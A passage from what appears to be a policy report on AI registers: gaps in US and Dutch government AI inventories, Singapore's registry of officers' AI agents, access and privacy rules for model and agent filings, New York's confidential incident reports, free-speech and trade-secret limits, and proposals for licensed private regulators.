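That figure makes the register look worse than it was, because many of the systems were experiments or no longer in use. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* also notes that agencies did not have to register all of them. Only 120 were in use, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those, the register covered only 18% of them. The auditor did not count military and intelligence systems or employees' casual use of tools such as ChatGPT,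 as NL Times (2024) reported.

Other comparisons cover single agencies. The US Government Accountability Office examined the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2025, Dutch ministries sent parliament figures for the Tax Administration and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency.

| Body | Known systems | Registered | Coverage | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
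| IRS, August 2022 | 53 | 10 | 19% | Definitions of AI later changed |
| IRS public list, December 2024 | 107 | 49 | 46% | The law lets agencies withhold some uses |
| Dutch central government, 2024 | 433 | About 22 | 5% | Includes experiments and retired systems |
| Dutch Tax Administration, 2025 | 84 | 35 | 42% | One entry may cover several algorithms |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency, 2025 | 38 | 9 | 24% | Some may not have needed an entry |

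The first row combines the 10 uses that the IRS published in 2022 with 43 that had already begun but did not enter its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The second row mostly reflects exemptions rather than neglect, because the IRS could have published only 61 (48%) of the 126 uses that were active in June 2025.

Open State, a Dutch transparency group, gives a harsher figure in *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024). It claims that after two years the government had published 2% of its "impactful" algorithms, those that significantly affect people. That percentage depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist, so the agencies' own counts are better evidence.

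A register of frontier models should be easier to complete than these government lists, because a few developers make the models and each knows what it has trained. A register of agents would be more like the government lists, because it would have to cover many small systems that staff can buy or set up without telling anyone.

### Why entries are missing or vague

Officials often disagree about what counts as AI and what counts as a single system. US agencies had to list even simple regression models in 2023 but not in 2024. GAO's earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, and two agencies had listed things that turned out not to be AI. The IRS had a tool for selecting tax returns for research audits, and two other units that look for people who have underpaid began using it too. GAO wanted a separate entry for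 each use because the risks may differ. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because all three uses had a similar goal.

The definition of "high-impact" causes similar problems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count AI uses as high-impact when the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, applied the label even to tools whose output was not the sole basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

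Staff may also not know they are using AI. The IRS pays the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and the officials responsible told GAO they had not known that its service used AI. Government contracts usually specify the result an agency wants rather than the technology, so officials can read a contract without learning that the service uses AI.

Exemptions keep many other systems out of the registers. The Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community don't report to the US inventory, and agencies can withhold sensitive uses and some research. IRS criminal investigators went beyond these exemptions, leaving several tools out of the agency's internal inventory partly because they feared revealing them to people outside law enforcement. For sensitive cases, GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a more detailed one in a separate list.

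An agency that ignores the duty to publish an AI inventory may face few consequences. GAO can recommend that it comply but can't fine it. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal rules required one. For part of that time, officials believed they had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). The agency's first inventory, in March 2026, had seven entries.

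Some agencies also have reasons to disclose less. The Netherlands Court of Audit found an incentive to classify systems as low risk, and Open State reported that public bodies saw transparency as a risk. At the IRS, the problem was partly a lack of staff. It stopped reviewing the quality of entries after job cuts in early 2025, and GAO found 62 entries with at least one fault. New York's DIGIT could also lack the staff to review developers' filings.

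### What has made the lists better

No one has run a controlled test of different remedies, but several changes were followed by fuller lists. NASA attributed its longer list to new reporting requirements and feedback on its previous inventory. IRS criminal investigators said they planned to add seven uses and that OMB's 2025 rules were clearer about commercial tools.

Outside audits have also helped. After GAO pointed out that the ID.me systems were missing, the IRS began adding two entries. Searching for systems seems to work better than waiting for staff to report them. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had published only four algorithms before a task force searched for others, and the agency then published nine more.

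Deadlines have had mixed results. British departments reportedly met theirs, and the Dutch register grew quickly in the year ministries had promised the lower house of parliament they would register their high-risk AI. In the United States, agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum safety standards or end them. Around that time, some agencies added details to their entries, while others removed the high-impact label.

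Brookings could match 207 AI uses that agencies had labelled risky in 2024 with entries for 2025. Agencies kept 175 of them in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Most agencies therefore did not use the new definition to escape the rules, but the downgrades show why someone outside the agency should check its labels.

Other remedies are plausible but have less evidence. The IRS could search its contracts for words that suggest AI, and an official who tested this method considered it feasible. OMB has told agencies to make vendors disclose AI where appropriate, which would directly address the ID.me problem if vendors answer accurately. Permanent identification numbers would also help, because researchers lose track of a system when an agency renames it.

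### Singapore's registry of agents

Singapore is developing a registry for the AI agents of about 150,000 public officers. It will track who owns each agent and what it does, according to *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (Thian, 2026). GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building the registry into AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools for tasks such as drafting reports, managing schedules and writing code. In mid-2026, GovTech was testing the tools with some officers and planned a wider rollout later that year.

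A list of software systems would need only one entry for an assistant that every officer used, but Singapore's registry would need 300,000 entries if each officer had two agents. In the United States, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable to report every instance of AI in off-the-shelf products individually, so agencies report these uses in consolidated form. Singapore may be able to keep a longer list because its officers will work through a shared platform, which could create an entry automatically whenever someone sets up an agent.

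The platform will also restrict what agents can do. Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore to create registry for AI agents* (2026) reports that GovTech is developing blocks on actions such as deleting files or emailing people outside the government. These blocks should apply even when an officer uses another company's tools. Officials can use a yearly inventory to find out that an email assistant exists, but not to stop it from sending 5,000 messages by mistake.

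If an agent changes the wrong records in a housing database, the registry should show which officer owns the agent and what it did, so the agency can stop it and repair the damage. A resident who lost a benefit would still complain to the agency, because owning the agent would not normally make the officer personally liable. The registry would also need a rule for officers who change jobs. Otherwise an agent could keep running under the name of someone who no longer supervises it.

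GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, says the registry is meant to improve visibility and security. That makes it closer to the IRS's internal inventory than to Canada's public register. It would probably miss an agent that an officer ran secretly on a private account.

### Whether a register makes bad systems look acceptable

Das and colleagues argue that a public register can give an appearance of accountability without helping anyone challenge a decision. They call this "visibility without contestability". In their view, Canada's register presents AI as a reliable, time-saving tool and leaves out much of the human judgement needed to use it. One entry describes software that checks identity documents "when certain criteria are met". A blurred photograph or a new kind of fraud could still cause an error, which an officer would have to deal with.

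Officials might mistake a register entry for a sign of approval. If a system wrongly stops people's benefits, a minister could answer questions about it by saying that it is in the official register, even though nobody had to show that it was accurate or lawful before listing it. Describing such a system better would not make it fair, and it may need to be withdrawn.

Defenders reply that people cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. The Dutch data protection authority, in a statement reposted in Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, says that registration makes organisations more aware of their own algorithms and lets citizens, journalists and regulators hold those organisations to account. *Designing transparency for government AI* points to the algorithm that estimated British students' exam grades in 2020 and unfairly favoured private schools. It argues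 that sharing information during development can reveal such problems before a system affects people.

Some evidence supports the defenders' view. Brookings used the American inventory to find the missing safeguards and the downgraded law enforcement tools. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about protecting veterans than in the previous year, and said this gave her less confidence in the people running the systems. In these cases the register made the government look worse. But the people using it were specialists, and a veteran who wanted to overturn a decision would have needed much more help.

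Published entries also need to be easy to find and informative. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative.

The objection is strongest when the form has no field for safeguards. American agencies must describe an appeal process for high-impact uses, so a reader can notice if that field is blank. The fields that Das and colleagues list for Canada include nothing on appeals, so an entry can look complete without mentioning them. Das and colleagues want governments to redesign such registers. It would help if any letter telling someone about a decision made with the system linked to its entry, and if the entry named an official who can review the decision. Governments could also state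 on every entry that registration is not approval.

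## Who may see registry data, and whether governments can use it

Governments publish lists of their own AI systems so that outsiders can criticise those systems. A register of private companies' models or agents would also hold trade secrets and some information about people's private dealings, so its designer has to decide who may read each field. If only officials can read a filing, its value depends on whether the government has the staff and knowledge to use it.

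### Four access rules

| Rule | Who gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Government only | Officials, who can compare all developers; developers, who keep their secrets from rivals | Outsiders cannot tell whether officials read the filings or acted on them |
| Partly public | Buyers, journalists and researchers | Too few public fields tell buyers nothing, and too many help rivals and attackers |
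| Tiered access | Auditors and regulators, who see more than the public does | More people hold the data, so a leak is likelier and harder to trace |
| Escrow opened by legal process | Principals, who keep their privacy unless their agent does harm | Victims face delay and legal costs |

Hadfield wants only governments to have access to model filings, because the filings are meant to make models legible to the state. Separate laws could require companies to publish other information. McKernon and colleagues would also start with government-only access, except for a public, searchable list that buyers would check. They say a private registry would be easier to set up quickly, partly because it would face less public scrutiny. That may appeal to legislators, but it gives the public less reason to trust the registry.

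Older registers often publish some information and withhold the rest. The FDA publishes basic facts about each drug and its approval status, but withholds proprietary details. The EU's chemicals register publishes how a substance is classified and labelled, but not its full composition. A model register could similarly publish a model's name, developer and intended uses while keeping its design secret.

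Deciding who should see test results is harder. If the register showed that a model gave useful answers about pathogens, a hospital might avoid the model, but a terrorist might seek it out. The register could list which tests the developer ran, with the detailed results available only to officials and approved auditors.

Escrow suits agents better than models. A seller needs the name of an agent's principal only if something goes wrong, but officials need to read a model's filing beforehand.

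### New York's secret incident reports

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the public cannot use the state's public-records law to obtain reports of critical safety incidents or developers' assessments of risk from internal use. This exemption still applies if DIGIT, the office that runs the register, passes a report to another agency, so a journalist whom DIGIT turned down could not get the same report from the state attorney general. However, federal records law would govern any copy DIGIT sent to a federal agency.

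From January 2028, DIGIT must write an annual report with anonymised totals. An incident that a developer reports in January 2027 might therefore stay out of public view for a year, and the public might never learn which company was involved.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Engineers who have 72 hours to file will get some facts wrong, and they may write less frankly if they expect their reports to be made public. Pilots' safety reports to NASA are confidential for the same reason, and that system has worked for decades.

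But the exemption also prevents the public from checking DIGIT. If a developer reported the same fault three times and officials did nothing, nobody outside government would know, and other developers might not hear of the fault. The legislature's findings in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449* call for timely information for both the government and the public, yet the public will get only a yearly summary of incidents. The Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* credits the Act with expanding access to incident reports, but the exemption confines that access largely to officials. In IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, described transparency as "a baseline for any form of oversight." He was discussing the whole Act, but his point also applies to DIGIT.

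Delaying publication would address most of the arguments for secrecy. DIGIT could publish each report, with redactions, once the developer had fixed the problem or after six months. The Act already lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish themselves, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years.

The exemption does not mention the disclosure statement, which lists a private developer's main owners. A request for that list would probably fall under the ordinary public-records rules, which have their own exceptions for trade secrets and privacy.

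### A target for thieves

A spy could learn a great deal from a full model register. McKernon and colleagues warn about exposing details of a model's design, the results of its capability tests and the names of people with access to it. Their proposed register would also record how each developer protects its model weights, so a stolen copy of the register would show which company's weights were easiest to steal.

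Hackers have broken into official filing systems before. In 2016 they got into EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings, and read earnings announcements before publication. The SEC later accused a group of traders of making more than $4 million by trading on the stolen information.

The usual safeguard is data minimisation, which means collecting only what the registry needs. McKernon and colleagues add that the registry should follow an international security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. New York has gone furthest in minimising, since its disclosure statement contains little that a rival laboratory would want. The quarterly summaries of internal risks are more sensitive, and DIGIT must restrict them to authorised staff. But minimisation cannot protect test results and security measures, the fields officials need most, because a registry that leaves them out loses much of its value.

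A government could also keep developers' names in one database and technical details in another, under code numbers. China's agent identity system divides its records between two agencies in this way. Separation protects one person among millions much better than one developer among ten, because a thief who knew the industry could probably work out whose model an entry described from the model's size and release date.

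### Records of what people read, buy and say

A register of agents raises a different privacy problem, because an agent may visit a pharmacy, a political party and a divorce lawyer for the same person. Suppose it shows its ID to 40 services a day, and each service asks the registry whether the ID is valid. The registry will receive

40 × 365 = 14,600

queries about that agent in a year. Even if it never sees what the agent bought or read, a query from a cancer clinic reveals something about the agent's principal.

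Many web browsers used to ask the issuer of a website's security certificate whether the certificate was still valid, which told the issuer what site someone was visiting. Let's Encrypt, the free certificate service, stopped answering such queries in 2025, citing privacy, and now publishes lists of cancelled certificates instead. An agent registry could likewise publish a list of cancelled IDs for sellers to download, so it would not learn who was dealing with whom. It could not use this method to enforce one spending limit across 1,000 copies of an agent, because that would require sellers to report every order.

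Hadfield and colleagues recognise that centralised registries could expose sensitive information. They want minimal data and clear rules about who may use it and for what purpose. Purpose limits make misuse illegal, but a later government may ignore or reinterpret them. Hadfield cites tax records as an example of information that companies can safely give to the state. But in 2025 the IRS agreed to help immigration officers find people, and gave the officers the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. That November, a federal judge halted the sharing because it had probably broken the law on tax confidentiality, but the IRS had already handed over the addresses.

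The government might still be able to get records from a private registry. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in records held by their bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) required police to get a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, but it did not overrule *Miller*. Unless a statute specifically protects agent records, police might therefore be able to get many of them with a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval.

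Legislators could require a judge to approve each request for a principal's name. This would stop officials from browsing the register, but it would not stop a private registry from selling its records to advertisers. Requiring registries to delete routine queries after, say, 30 days would protect people from both, though it would also destroy evidence of frauds that victims discovered later.

### Using filings against a disfavoured company

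A hostile official could misuse a register without breaking any rule about who may read it. DIGIT has discretion over which incident reports to pass to other agencies, so it could send one company's reports to prosecutors and withhold a rival's. It could also demand extra information from a critic of the governor, or use the list of owners to pressure the critic's investors. Some observers suspected similar favouritism in the federal suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

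DIGIT's parent department has faced an accusation of this kind. The National Rifle Association (NRA) claimed that Maria Vullo, a former head of the department, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because it supported gun rights. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. But in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

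Judicial approval is the strongest safeguard against an unfair order to suspend a model, but it doesn't prevent threatening phone calls or leaks to friendly newspapers, which officials make without asking a judge. A registry could make these abuses easier to prove by keeping a permanent log of which officials opened each filing and where they sent it, and by letting an independent inspector read the log.

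### Free speech and trade secrets

Companies can challenge a disclosure law as compelled speech under the First Amendment. They can also argue that disclosure takes their trade secrets, which are a form of property, without compensation.

| Case | Ruling | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) | Releasing trade secrets that the government promised to protect can require compensation | Still the leading case on trade secrets in government filings |
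| *Zauderer* (1985) | States may require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising if the burden is reasonable | Still the main defence of disclosure laws; a 2018 ruling narrowed it |
| *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) | California could not make all charities file the names of their major donors | Still binding |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | California probably could not make online firms write reports on how they might harm children | An appeals court ruling at an early stage of the case |
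| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | California probably could not make social media firms report how they define hate speech | In 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions |
| *xAI v. Bonta* | In March 2026 a trial judge refused to block a law requiring summaries of training data | A preliminary decision, not a final ruling on the law |

These cases favour a register of facts, such as a company's address or a model's training compute. A developer's judgement of how its model might cause a catastrophe is closer to the reports in *NetChoice*. The law in that case let companies report to the state confidentially, and the court still objected, so making a register confidential does not remove the free-speech problem.

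The ruling on charities also shows that secret filings can leak and go largely unused. California had promised to keep donors' names confidential, but the charities found nearly 2,000 of the forms listing them on the attorney general's public website. The Supreme Court also noted that the state rarely used the forms to start investigations. AI developers may not share donors' right to associate privately, but a government that never reads the filings it collects will find it harder to convince a judge that it needs them.

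*Monsanto* concerned data that a company had given the government to register pesticides. For part of the period, the law had promised confidentiality, and the government could owe compensation for breaking that promise. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed to allow disclosure. If a model register starts out confidential, as McKernon and colleagues suggest, legislators can later make new filings public with much less legal risk than old ones. They should therefore decide before the first filing what officials may release, and when.

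### Who would read the filings

DIGIT's first full-time employee, announced in September, is Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA reports that existing Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI are helping him, and that the state plans to hire more people. According to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), Governor Hochul proposed DIGIT as the central body for digital safety, coordinating policy on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots as well as frontier models.

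Reading the forms would not take many people. The federal government once estimated that 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on more detailed reports. If officials needed a quarter of that time to review them, the work would take 1,250 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Checking whether the reports are true takes far more expertise.

The fees DIGIT charges developers can help pay for that expertise, but a state office would still struggle to match what AI companies pay their engineers.

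In November 2026, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that 80 researchers will test AI systems for safety and security. Its interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). The Paypers reports that the project has $55 million in donations and capital, and that the centre will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The centre can also use Empire AI's computers, which have about $340 million in public funding and $160 million in private funding.

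The centre has more expertise than DIGIT but less access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. Hadfield explains that testing a released model from outside is also incomplete, because a tester can ask a chatbot about suicide and judge the answer but cannot see how often real users ask such questions or whether the developer has since changed the model. DIGIT could argue that a centre at a state university is one of the government bodies it may give confidential reports to. But some of the researchers work for private universities, so the state would need rules on who could see what.

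In June 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. Congress provided $10 million for the institute in 2024, a tenth of the estimated cost of training one model at New York's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let its staff test models before release. New York will therefore have a legal right to certain filings but few people who can test them, and CAISI, which has testers, keeps no register.

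### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", in which private regulators would supply the missing expertise. The government would set a goal that AI companies must meet, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers. It would license several private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits, and each AI company would have to choose and pay one. The regulator would turn the government's goal into technical requirements, test the company's systems and expel the company if it failed. Officials would check the regulators' results and could cancel the licence of any that let its clients miss the goal.

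Hadfield suggests that a model should not make a biological weapons attack easier than existing tools already do. One private regulator might test this by giving volunteers laboratory problems, and another might study the model's internal workings. These regulators would compete to find cheaper or more accurate methods. Elected governments, not AI companies, would still decide how much risk to accept.

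The closest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The SEC supervises it and must approve its rules. But FINRA is the only such body for brokers, so the SEC could hardly close it without leaving them unsupervised. With several licensed regulators, the government could close a bad one and its clients could move to another.

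AI companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. McKernon and colleagues, whose group includes Hadfield, warn against outsourcing a registry for similar reasons. They point out that reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and that investigators partly blamed Boeing's own safety certification for crashes of its aircraft. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers, and that its competitors would have an incentive to report it. She concedes that everything depends on the government's ability to supervise the regulators.

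That supervision would work much better for common harms than for rare ones. Officials can count car accidents every month. Suppose instead that a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance. The probabilities that ten years pass without one are

0.99^10 ≈ 90% and 0.999^10 ≈ 99%

so officials would probably see the same clean record for both. They would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

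The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. With ten developers split equally among five regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield says a regulatory market needs enough customers to support competition, and frontier AI may not have them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned these factories' auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced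 their pollution.

A government could adapt Hadfield and Clark's proposal in the same way by assigning private regulators to AI companies instead of letting the companies choose. The regulators would compete less on price, but they could still compete for licences by developing better tests. The government could pay them from fees like those DIGIT will charge, and hire a second team to repeat a sample of their work.
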